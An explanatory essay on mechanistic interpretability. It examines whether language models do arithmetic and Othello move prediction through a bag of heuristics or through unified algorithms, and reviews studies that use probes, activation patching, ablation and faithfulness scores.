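# Bags of heuristics and unified algorithms in language model computation

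## What it means for a network to follow rules or run an algorithm

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. It learns its procedures during training, so nobody writes them by hand. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those procedures from the network's internal parts, much as an engineer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Researchers disagree about what kind of procedure there is to recover. When a model completes "47 + 25 =" with 72, it may be running one general method of addition, or it may be summing the effects of many narrow rules, none of which amounts to addition.

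Researchers have described some of the same models both ways. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that four models rely on a "bag of heuristics", while Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, concluded that three models run a single algorithm.

The dispute matters mostly because it affects how well we can predict what a network will do. Someone who knows how a thermostat works can tell what it will do on a day colder than any on record. People hope for the same from neural networks. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) write in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* that a symbolic algorithm which faithfully explains a network can provide guarantees about its behavior. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution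 Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this hope. It predicted whether models would answer unfamiliar inputs correctly, and the predictions were better when they used internal variables that cause the answer than when they used features chosen without regard to cause. But the prediction about the thermostat is justified only if the thermostat works the same way in the cold, and it is not obvious that a bag of heuristics has any mechanism that stays the same on unfamiliar inputs.

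### Three ways to add 47 and 25

One way to add two numbers is to look up the answer in a table. A table with an entry for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, and the entry for 47 and 25 is 72. The table can't give the answer for a pair it doesn't contain, even if it contains many neighboring pairs. Storing particular answers for particular inputs is called *memorization*. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case in 1981, a machine (now known as "Blockhead") that passes for intelligent by looking up all its replies. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, reject this as a picture of language models. They argue that one model can contain a hierarchy of mechanisms, from memorized fragments through shallow heuristics to compact general circuits.

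Partial rules get further than the table. Suppose each of these adds one point to every answer it favors:

- If one number ends in 7 and the other in 5, favor answers that end in 2.
- If the first number lies between 45 and 54 and the second between 20 and 29, favor answers from 65 to 80.
- If both numbers are odd, favor even answers.

For 47 + 25, the answer 72 gets three points and no other number gets more than two. With similar rules for the other final digits, the same bag gets 51 + 23 right, even though that pair is new. For 46 + 22, it leaves 68 and 78 tied, so it needs more rules. Its answer to 53 + 29 is off by ten because the size rule stops at 80, so 72 again gets three points and the correct answer, 82, gets two. No size rule applies to 1,847 + 2,625, so every number that ends in 2 ties for first place.

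Another way to add is the carrying method children learn. To add 47 and 25, add 7 and 5 to get 12, write 2 and carry 1, then add 4, 2 and the carried 1 to get 7, which gives 72. The same steps, repeated over more columns, give 4,472 for 1,847 + 2,625, and they work just as well on numbers never seen before.

A *heuristic* is a narrow rule that responds to one pattern in the input and favors certain answers, but is not right on every input. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) defines this last condition formally. If g is the correct rule for a task and f is a rule that uses only one cue, f is a heuristic when f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. The last-digit rule is a heuristic by this definition because, although it never rules out the right sum, it cannot choose between 62 and 72 on its own.

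A *bag of heuristics* is a collection of many heuristics whose separate contributions add up to give the answer, with no fixed order among them. In the notation of Sasaki and colleagues, the preference for an answer is

A(x) = w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + … + wₘcₘ(x)

where each c is a cue and each w is its weight. (In the example above, all the weights are one.) Nikankin and colleagues reach the term from the other end: they classify individual units of the network by the inputs that activate them and the answers they promote. Two papers can therefore both report heuristics and have measured rather different things.

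A *unified algorithm* is a single procedure that has a short description and produces the answer for every input in its range. The description must be short because otherwise a complete table of answers would also qualify.

Prediction seems to depend on the remaining term, *invariant mechanism*, which means an internal process that keeps working in the same way over a stated range of changes to the input. The term means little unless the range is stated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats every mechanistic explanation as relative to a behavior and a distribution of examples. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) proposes testing whether an account describes a real mechanism by checking whether it still predicts behavior after a shift that preserves the mechanism and breaks the rival shortcuts.

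The distinction between algorithms and heuristics is different from the distinction between invariant and unstable computation. In the example, the last-digit rule works in exactly the same way for 47 and for 1,847, so a single heuristic can be invariant over a huge range even though the bag of heuristics around it breaks down. A network could also use an algorithm on only some inputs, for instance by carrying digits properly for short numbers and doing something else for long ones.

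A lookup table, a large enough bag of heuristics and the carrying algorithm all give the same answers on familiar sums. Errors can help distinguish them; an answer that is off by exactly ten, for example, suggests a bag of heuristics. But a model that makes few errors provides little of this evidence, so researchers also examine its internal computation.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. The usual description of their internals comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

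A language model receives text as *tokens*, short chunks of characters. Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000. So "47 + 25 =" is four tokens: 47, the plus sign, 25 and the equals sign. This matters to the dispute because carrying works on digits, and the model receives 47 as one symbol. Nikankin and colleagues caution that studying models that read numbers digit by digit might lead to different conclusions.

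The model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. That vector is the starting value of a running state, the *residual stream*, at the token's position. Each layer of the network reads the running state and adds something back to it, so that at any depth

running state = starting vector + everything that earlier parts have added

The parts have no other channel between them, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) spells out. Two kinds of part do the work. *Attention heads* move information between positions: a head reads the running state at the current and earlier tokens and writes to the current one. In the example, heads have to bring 47 and 25 to the equals sign, because the answer appears there. The feed-forward layers, or *MLP layers*, work on each position alone and consist of *neurons*. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons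 Form-Invariant?*, write the output y of such a layer, for an input x, as

y = H₁V₁ + H₂V₂ + … , with Hᵢ = σ(x · Kᵢ)

Here Kᵢ is the pattern neuron i responds to, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, Hᵢ is how strongly the neuron fires, and Vᵢ is the fixed vector it adds to the running state. For example, a neuron could fire when the sum of the two numbers is between 65 and 80, and add a vector that favors answers in that range.

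After the last layer, the model converts the running state at the final position into *logits*, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most likely continuation. A *single pass* is one run from input to next token.

A transformer's neurons add vectors to the same running state whether the network runs a single algorithm or a bag of heuristics. This design can make a transformer look like a bag of heuristics, but the summation by itself doesn't show which of the two it is. That depends on whether the neurons' contributions together form a procedure.

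### How researchers look inside

A *linear probe* tests whether information is present at a given place in a model. Researchers record the running state at one layer and one position for many prompts, fit a linear classifier that predicts, for example, the sum from that record, and check it on prompts they held back. Naganna and colleagues used roughly 9,000 to 10,000 correctly answered prompts for each model and format, with a fifth held back. A successful probe shows that the answer is readable there, but not that the model uses it, because something in an earlier layer may cause both the readable trace and the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress this point in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*.

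*Activation patching* tests whether a part of a network causally affects its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some internal values during one run with values saved from a run on another input. For example, one could save the output of a single head, layer or neuron during a run on "31 + 12 =" and substitute it during a run on "47 + 25 =". If the probability of 72 falls and that of 43 rises, the part carried information about the sum. Repeating this for every part and averaging over many prompts shows which parts matter. The subset of parts that carries out the task is called the task's *circuit*.

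*Ablation* removes a part's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many prompts. Using the average is less disruptive because the part still contributes something typical, but nothing specific to the prompt. Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, and ablating only the circuit tests whether it is necessary. Joshi and colleagues stress that these results show only that the ablation had an effect on the prompts tested, and that a different circuit might have passed as well.

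All this is simplest when each neuron carries one piece of information, but often that isn't the case. Geiger and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to handle the harder case. In their toy example, a tiny network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two neurons holds a blend of both. On the input (0, 1), the neurons take the values −0.34 and 0.94. The network adds them and subtracts 1.8 to get −1.2, which means "false" because it is negative.

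Suppose that the first neuron stands for the first input. Replacing its value with 0.60, its value in a run on (1, 1), should then change the answer to "true". The total instead comes to −0.26, so the answer is still "false". The network does have a separate variable for its first input, but it lies along a direction that matches neither neuron. Undoing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives a total of about 0.08 and the answer "true".

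DAS searches for such directions in large networks by gradually adjusting a rotation until the swaps have the effects expected under a proposed algorithm. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis. The measure of success is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

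Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied an extended version of the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. They instructed it to say yes only if a price fell between two bounds, and wrote down four algorithms that solve the task perfectly. Two check the price against one or both bounds, and another measures its distance from the midpoint. All four give the same correct outputs, but the swaps distinguished between them. The bound-checking variables scored at or above the model's own task accuracy of 0.85, while the other two algorithms peaked at around 0.72.

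This is good evidence that Alpaca checks bounds, but only relative to the alternatives that researchers thought of. Even a perfect score can be misleading. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one word implies another (as "dog" implies "mammal"). The variable for that relation scored 100 percent, but it turned out to be the identities of the two words stored side by side.

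### Scoring faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is how far an account or a circuit reproduces what the full network does, and by the same internal causes. Nikankin and colleagues score a circuit c with

F(c) = (NL(c) − NL(∅)) / (NL(M) − NL(∅))

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. NL(M) is the NL of the intact model. NL(∅) is the NL when every part of the model is ablated by replacing it with its average, and NL(c) is the NL when only the parts outside the circuit are ablated this way.

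In an invented example, the intact model answers 47 + 25 correctly, so 72 has the highest logit and NL(M) = 1. With everything ablated, 72 has a logit of 4 and the top token has a logit of 20, so NL(∅) = 0.20. With only the circuit left, 72 has a logit of 23 and the top token has a logit of 25, so NL(c) = 0.92. The score is (0.92 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.90.

Despite this high score, the circuit gets the sum wrong because another token has a logit of 25. On a single prompt that the intact model gets right, any score below 1 means that the right answer, here 72, no longer has the highest logit. The score measures how much of the push toward the right answer survives, not the share of sums that the circuit still gets right.

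The whole network trivially scores 1, so researchers look for small circuits that score high. Which circuit scores highest depends partly on the ablation method, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024). The score also applies only to the prompts tested. Nikankin and colleagues evaluated their circuits on prompts that the model already answered correctly, as did Naganna and colleagues. This is a sensible way to isolate the mechanism behind correct answers, but a poor guide to what happens on other prompts.

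### Which models and tasks the evidence covers

Most findings in this dispute concern a single pass over a short prompt, in models of about 1 to 70 billion parameters. Mechanistic interpretability as a whole has a similar bias. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

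In *written-out reasoning*, a model produces intermediate steps as text and reads them back before it answers. It could carry digits in this text, one column at a time, even if every single pass relied on heuristics. Sasaki and colleagues found that a small model built for such reasoning often converted units explicitly in its output before comparing two quantities. They did not extend their internal analysis to this model, because the relevant information may be spread over many generated tokens, which makes it much less clear where to look.

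## The case for heuristics: how four language models do arithmetic

The most detailed evidence for heuristics comes from Nikankin and colleagues (ICLR 2025). They examined single forward passes in four models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They didn't train the models further on arithmetic, because they wanted to know what ordinary training on text produces.

Each prompt is two whole numbers from 0 to 300 joined by an operator and followed by an equals sign. Division drops the remainder, so the right answer to 45 ÷ 4 is 11. The researchers left out prompts whose answer is negative or takes more than one token. They also kept only the prompts that the model answers correctly, which excludes many more prompts for some models than for others. Llama3-8B gets 97 percent of additions and 96 percent of subtractions right, compared with 30 percent and 4 percent for Pythia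 and 23 percent and 9 percent for GPT-J.

Their running example is 226 − 68, with the answer 158.

### From the whole network to 200 neurons per layer

The first step was to find out which parts of the network matter. The researchers used activation patching on one attention head or MLP layer at a time, at a single token, with values from an unrelated prompt such as 21 + 17. They scored the effect of a patch on 226 − 68 as

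E = ½ [ (P′(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P′(158)) / P′(158) ]

where P is a probability before the patch and P′ is the same probability after it. In an invented example, the patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.90 to 0.60 and raises that of 38 from 0.001 to 0.003. The two terms are then 2 and 0.5, and E is 1.25. A patch that changes nothing scores 0.

The high-scoring parts of Llama3-8B form a pipeline. The first MLP layer works on each number separately and adds simple features of it to the running state. One of its neurons fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8, such as 68. A few attention heads then copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the equals sign. When the researchers blocked information from earlier tokens from reaching the tokens that the main heads copy from, performance did not change.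 So the model does not seem to combine 226 with 68 until both have reached the equals sign. The MLP layers in the second half of the network then do most of the computation.

Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operators, which is less impressive than it looks because the circuit still contained every MLP layer at this stage.

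To find out where the answer appears, the researchers trained linear probes to pick it out of 1,000 candidates. The probes succeeded only at the final token, from layer 16 of 32 onward. Interventions on the same model in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) support this boundary. Yan overwrote the running state at the final token with the state from another addition. This never transferred the other prompt's answer up to layer 16 and always did from layer 17 onward. Turning off all attention from layer 18 onward left at least 99.9 percent of the correct answers intact, so everything the model needs is at the final token by then. But Yan's patches would also work if the final token held the two numbers separately and a later layer combined them.

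Next, Nikankin and colleagues repeated the patching one neuron at a time. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough for high faithfulness when the researchers replaced the other neurons in the middle and late layers with averages. The four operators use partly different neurons. On average, the sets for two operators share 54 percent of their combined members. The researchers therefore treated each operator as having its own circuit, with 3,200 neurons spread over 16 layers. There are 90,601 possible additions of two numbers from 0 to 300, so the model can't be using a pure lookup table with a separate neuron for each one.

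### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

The researchers plotted the activity of each of these neurons on a grid, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, to see which prompts make it fire. To see which answers the neuron's output vector favors, they used the *logit lens*, which converts the vector directly into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary.

One neuron in layer 24 fires strongly on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its vector raises the scores of numbers in that range. On 226 − 68, it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, and of many wrong answers nearby. Nikankin and colleagues call this a *direct heuristic*, meaning that the neuron responds to both operands together and raises the scores of answers in the matching range.

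An *indirect heuristic* responds to a single number, and its vector often has no visible connection to the answer. For instance, one neuron in layer 16 fires when either number being added is small, but the tokens its vector promotes most include 922, 169, 322 and 258. The researchers think these neurons supply features that later layers use.

They sorted what they saw into five types of rule:

| Rule type | The neuron fires when | Example |
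|---|---|---|
| Range | one of the numbers, or the result, lies in an interval | subtractions with a result from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | one of the numbers, or the result, leaves a certain remainder | subtractions with a result divisible by 8; favors 192, 384 and 288 |
| Digit pattern | one of the numbers, or the result, matches a three-digit template | additions with a 6 in the tens place of the result; favors 164, 163 and 464 |
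| Identical operands | the two numbers are equal | subtractions of a number from itself; favors 0 |
| Multiple results (division only) | the result belongs to a small set of unrelated numbers | divisions with the result 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

Most types cover many specific rules. Ranges for the first three operators are 10, 30, 50 or 100 numbers long and can overlap. Modulo rules use the divisors 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15. A template such as "1.2" matches any number with a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.

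As with 47 + 25, a few such rules can identify the answer. Only 158 lies between 150 and 180, ends in 8 and has a 5 in the tens place. The hypothesis is that the model does this with far more neurons, each of which has only a small effect.

### How a neuron gets its label

The researchers labeled the neurons with a program. To test a neuron against a rule such as "the result lies between 150 and 180", the program lists all the prompts that the rule covers, then lists the same number of prompts on which the neuron is most active. For direct heuristics, it ranks prompts by the neuron's activity multiplied by the score its vector gives the correct answer. The neuron gets the label if the two lists overlap by at least 60 percent, and it can get several labels. In Llama3-8B, 91 percent of the top neurons got at least one label. The researchers inspected neurons that got none and could not identify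 a clear pattern in them.

Nobody knows the true function of these neurons, so the researchers could not set the threshold by checking matches against known answers. They chose 0.6 by estimating by hand how many false and missed matches each threshold would produce.

A 60 percent overlap is much stronger evidence for some rules than for others. The rule "the first number is even" covers about half of all additions, so a neuron that fired at random would overlap with it by about 50 percent. A mild preference for even numbers is enough for a neuron to be matched to this rule. For a rule that covers one addition in a hundred, random firing gives an overlap of only about 1 percent, so 60 percent is strong evidence. The 91 percent figure includes both weak and strong matches.

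The share of neurons that get a label also depends on which neurons are tested. Naganna and colleagues applied the same procedure and threshold to Llama-3-8B, but only to neurons that also matter in word problems and code. They report labeling all of the multiplication neurons, 95 percent of the subtraction neurons, 76 percent of the addition neurons and 55 percent of the division neurons.

The rule-like neurons are probably not an artifact of the method used to find them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used a different method, tracing how individual neurons contribute to the output, and found the same kinds of neurons in a related model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. These include neurons that track the last digit of a sum and neurons that track whether the sum is even.

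### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to test whether the labeled neurons help produce the right answer, since a label only describes when a neuron fires.

In the first experiment, the researchers removed one rule at a time. For the rule "the first number is even", they would take 100 correctly answered prompts that fit it, such as 226 − 68, and 100 that don't. They then set every neuron labeled with that rule to zero and measured accuracy again. On average, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, on the prompts that fit the removed rule, and by less on the others.

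So about two thirds of the answers stayed the same after the removal of a rule that supposedly helps produce them. The researchers offer two explanations. Some rules have low recall, meaning their neurons don't fire on all the prompts they should. Several unrelated rules also support each answer, so the others can still produce it when one is removed.

The experiment can't exclude a third possibility, self-repair. When researchers delete one part of a network, other parts often compensate. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this undermines the usual practice of inferring how much a part contributes from the effect of deleting it. The second explanation assumes that the remaining neurons keep doing what they did before. With self-repair, some would do more, and the drop of 29 points would understate how much the removed neurons normally contribute.

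The second experiment removed neurons prompt by prompt. For 226 − 68, for example, the researchers used the two numbers and the correct result to work out which rules apply, then set the neurons that best match those rules to zero. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose rules don't apply to the prompt. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when they removed the matching neurons. The effect was larger in Llama3-70B than in Pythia or GPT-J, which are smaller and less capable, so this comparison gives no sign that models rely less on heuristics as they get larger.

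I find no stronger result in favor of heuristics in the study, one might say, than this one, because it involves a real prediction.

 From the labels alone, the researchers could pick out the neurons on which a particular sum depends.

The comparison is not quite fair, though. Neurons whose rules apply to a prompt are active on it, so setting them to zero changes much more than zeroing neurons whose rules don't apply, which are mostly inactive already. A better comparison would remove neurons that are just as active on 226 − 68 but have no matching label. Zero is also an arbitrary value for a neuron, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and there is no reason to expect it to represent a neutral state.

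### Why some answers are wrong

Llama3-8B gets some sums wrong. A bag of heuristics could fail either because it has too few rules for a prompt or because its rules give the right answer too little support. The researchers compared 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly.

The first explanation failed because the prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right. The second fit the data somewhat better, because the matching neurons gave the right answer slightly more total support on the prompts that the model got right. The researchers concluded that the main problem is weak promotion of the correct answer.

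A slight difference in averages doesn't explain much, because if the sum of these contributions decides the answer, it should separate right from wrong answers fairly sharply. It may fail to do so partly because the researchers measured only the support for the correct answer. In a bag of heuristics, the outcome depends on how that support compares with the support for the strongest competitor. The answer 158 can have plenty of support and still lose to 168. These numbers don't show how often that happens, so the failure analysis is consistent with the heuristic account but is only weak evidence for it.

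### How the rules develop during training

A model might start out with one mechanism and later replace it with another. To check this, the researchers used Pythia, because its developers had released copies from many points in training. They examined a copy every 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000, the earliest at which they considered the model good at arithmetic, to step 143,000, the last.

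The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually during training. At each earlier point, the researchers compared a circuit containing all the heuristic neurons present at that time with one containing only those that also belong to the final set. On average, the neurons from the final set accounted for 79 percent of the heuristics' total contribution. The model also had other heuristics during training, but they mattered less and faded.

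Nikankin and colleagues also repeated the prompt-by-prompt ablation at every point they examined in training. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero each time. They write on their project page that this makes another, algorithm-based mechanism "unlikely".

That conclusion is sound if the rival is a separate algorithm running alongside the heuristics on other neurons. Some correct answers should then survive when the heuristic neurons are removed, and almost none did. But the result doesn't count against an algorithm that uses the same neurons. Pythia's training history may also be a poor guide to how Llama3-8B became good at arithmetic, because Pythia never became good at it. Even at the end of training, it gets only 4 percent of subtractions right. Its best operator is division, at 75 percent, but half of the permitted division prompts have the answer 0.

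The researchers concluded that the models do arithmetic by combining many memorized rules, a mechanism that lies between a robust algorithm and memorized answers. They also suggested that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture, rather than adjustments to the activations of a trained model.

### How much the labels explain

The researchers chose the rule types by looking at activity patterns and naming the ones they recognized, then had a program count them. They acknowledge this limitation and would prefer a method that finds the categories without human bias. The problem is most obvious for the multiple-results type, where the program takes the set of results from the prompts that activate a neuron most strongly, then checks whether that set covers enough of those same prompts. With this much freedom, a label may show only that a neuron's activity has some regularity.

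The same neuron can also fit different descriptions. One that fires for results from 900 to 999 can be described equally well as a range rule or as a detector for a 9 in the hundreds place. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found such a neuron in Llama 3 8B and describe it as part of a group that handles the hundreds digit. Sasaki and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by defining their heuristics from the structure of the task before looking at any neuron.

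Low recall is a bigger problem than the researchers' brief discussion of it suggests. They use it to explain why ablation has only a partial effect, but it also means that the labels describe the neurons only loosely. A neuron labeled "the first number is even" may not activate on 226 − 68. The ablations remove whole neurons, including any behavior the labels don't capture. They don't test whether the model would still answer 158 if each neuron were replaced by the rule on its label. Without such a test, it remains possible that the model relies heavily on behavior the labels leave out, and that the named rules alone would get many problems wrong.

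Restricting the account to correct answers matters little for addition in Llama3-8B, which is nearly always right. For subtraction in Pythia, the account covers only one prompt in 25. On the other 24, the model could be using the same bag of heuristics and getting wrong answers, or it could be doing something else.

Llama 3 also has to produce 158 as one token, in one pass, whereas a model that writes one digit at a time can leave the later digits to later passes. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) compares the difficulty of the two using random guesses among valid number tokens, which are right once in 1,000 times for a three-digit token and once in 10 times for a single digit. Baeumel and colleagues make the stronger claim that the two kinds of model learn fundamentally different tasks.

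The available evidence gives little support to the idea that the bag of heuristics may be a response to an unusually hard demand, and that models that write one digit at a time may use something closer to the method taught in school. The school method starts from the right, but these models write the leftmost digit first, before any of the digits that could produce a carry. In *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), probes on Llama 3 recovered all three digits of a sum. On Gemma and Mistral, which write one digit at a time, they recovered the leading digit well but the last digit less than 24 percent of the time. The paper proposes that these models look only one digit ahead for a carry, a heuristic that fails when a carry starts further to the right.

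### Whether something coordinates the rules

The ablations show that a small share of neurons performs the last stage of the computation, that each rule's neurons matter more on some prompts than on others, and that no backup mechanism compensates when enough of these neurons are ablated. It's much less clear that the neurons act independently of one another.

Suppose that a model found the last digit of every answer by an exact procedure ending in ten neurons, one for each digit. Removing the neuron for 8 would impair the model's answer to 226 − 68, which ends in 8, but not its answer to 226 − 67, which ends in 9. The labeling program would label this neuron a digit-pattern rule, and both ablation experiments would give much the same results as they did, even though the neuron is part of an algorithm. Showing that neurons are specialized therefore doesn't tell us whether a model uses a bag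 of heuristics or an algorithm with specialized parts.

The study's own findings are also hard to reconcile with a strictly unordered bag. Indirect heuristics supply features for later layers to use, so at least some neurons have to act before others. Adding together many small contributions best describes the direct heuristics. None of the experiments tests how a direct heuristic depends on the indirect ones before it, which is where one would look for coordination. The researchers also selected neurons by patching them one at a time and ranking them, which could hide coordination. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) caution in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that effects measured separately may poorly predict what happens when several parts change together.

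The same benchmark, whose large team includes all four of the heuristics study's authors, contains a direct search for the carry, one coordinating mechanism. If Llama-3.1 8B has an internal variable for "carry the one", moving its value from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best match any method found for this variable gave the expected answer in 65 percent of cases. For two variables in multiple-choice science questions, the best matches in the same model reached 84 and 100 percent. This is some evidence that the model doesn't carry the way a schoolchild does, but it isn't evidence about algorithms without a carry.

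There are also signs of another kind of organization. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B whose output vectors point in the directions that encode the sum. Setting these neurons to zero cut addition accuracy from 95 to 24 percent, while setting all the other neurons in that layer's MLP to zero left it at 86 percent. The 28 neurons fall into groups, and each group's combined contributions give the sum's position on a circle with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A neuron from the period-5 group could easily be mistaken for a modulo rule if examined alone.

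## The case for heuristics outside arithmetic: board games, units and orbits

Researchers have also reported heuristics in models that find legal moves in a board game, compare lengths and weights, or predict the orbits of planets, which suggests that arithmetic is not a special case. These studies used different methods, so a flaw in how Nikankin and colleagues labeled neurons would not affect all of them.

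### Legal moves in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal if the new tile and another of the player's tiles enclose a straight line of the opponent's tiles along a row, column or diagonal. The enclosed tiles then change owner. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, now known as Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the list of earlier moves. In the training games, both players chose legal moves at random. The model has 8 layers and 25 million parameters. It never receives the board or the rules, yet its top prediction is illegal only about once in 10,000 times.

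Later work found that a linear probe on the middle layers recovers the state of each square with more than 99 percent accuracy if squares are labeled "mine", "theirs" or "blank" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. When researchers edited the model's running state so that the probe read a different board, the predicted moves changed to fit that board. So Othello-GPT seems to compute the board from the list of moves, then use the board to compute the legal moves.

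This leaves open how the network carries out each stage. In a 2024 interim report, four researchers offered their best guess, which was that the network uses a bag of independent heuristics.

A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one rule in detail. A4 is a square on the top edge of the board, and B4, C4 and D4 lie below it in the same column. The rule is:

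- If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are not blank, shift B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs".

This rule is often right, because a tile on the edge tends to enclose tiles below it, and whoever placed it is now the opponent of the player about to move. A single neuron in layer 1 (counting from 0) applies the rule. One neuron in layer 0 responds to the move A4 and helps activate the layer-1 neuron. Another neuron in layer 0 blocks the layer-1 neuron unless three attention heads signal that B4 was played earlier.

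But a tile on A4 can also enclose tiles along the top row or a diagonal, and then the tiles below may keep their owner. In 13 of the 50 games in the note, at least one of B4 and C4 did not end up as "theirs" after A4. In six of these games, one of the two squares was blank and the neuron did not fire, as the rule requires. In the other seven, B4 or C4 belonged to the player about to move, but the neuron fired anyway and pushed the internal board the wrong way. The probe's reading was still correct by layer 4 in all seven. In one of them, it read C4 as "theirs" after layer 2, undecided after layer 3 and "mine" after layer 4. Other parts of the network must outweigh the neuron's error, though the note doesn't identify them.

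The rule is also a small part of the computation. In the example that led to its discovery, the neuron supplied about 37 percent of the change at C4, and the move A4 accounted for about 60 percent of the neuron's activation. The rule therefore explains about 22 percent of the change (0.37 × 0.60). The claim that very many similar rules together produce the board is a conjecture.

### From the board to the legal moves

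The interim report has more systematic evidence about the second stage. There are 1,036 *board patterns* that can make a move legal. Each is a particular line of the opponent's tiles that runs from an empty square to one of the player's own tiles, and each square has 15 to 18 such patterns. The researchers treated each neuron as a detector that is either on or off, and looked for neurons that detect one pattern or a small group of patterns.

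They measured the match with the F1 score, which is high only if the neuron fires nearly every time one of its patterns is on the board and rarely otherwise. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 that serve a single move matched 75.2 percent of all patterns with a score above 0.99. Allowing any neuron and lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised the share to 90.6 percent. These matches are much closer than those in the arithmetic study, whose threshold corresponds to an F1 score of 0.6.

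The ablations were less impressive. Removing a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 percent on average and changed the probability of other squares by 0.03 percent, so the effect was specific but small. In the last layer, removing a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by 15 percent on average. The researchers suggest that these neurons even out the predictions, because the model was trained on random games, where the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability.

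Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. The move count helps guess which moves are legal, since corners and edges are more likely to be legal late in the game, but a correct Othello program would not need it.

The researchers acknowledged that they could not rule out a single succinct algorithm alongside the rules. They also worried that Othello-GPT is far too large for its task, which gives it room for thousands of rules. A smaller network might have to learn something more compact.

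### Later tests on Othello-GPT

The most direct follow-up is *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which two members of the 2024 team also worked on. The researchers tried to predict each neuron's activity with a small decision tree that applies up to four yes-or-no tests to the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

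They then replaced these well-explained neurons with the trees that described them, across whole layers, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average values, performance dropped sharply. The arithmetic study didn't test whether written-down rules could replace neurons in this way. The neurons that no tree could explain stayed in place, so the experiment doesn't show that rules alone are enough.

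In another experiment, Singh and colleagues chose two different patterns for each square that make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They removed the neurons for one pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other was. For the 48 playable squares outside the middle of the board, the move lost at least 99 percent of its probability in 7.7 percent of the positions with the targeted pattern and 0.76 percent of the others. This difference shows that the neurons serve particular patterns and not just particular squares. But the move kept more than 1 percent of its probability in over nine out of ten positions with the targeted pattern, and the researchers concluded that they were missing other mechanisms.

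The first stage has held up less well. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, looked for neurons that flip tiles by rule, for example "one tile lies between the new tile and C2 along this diagonal, so flip it". Many neurons seemed to fit such rules. For individual moves, Maar then worked out which rules applied and replaced the activations of all neurons that didn't match those rules with their averages. If the rules do the flipping, the remaining neurons should still flip the right tiles. Keeping them worked no better than averaging them out too, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that much of the layer remained.

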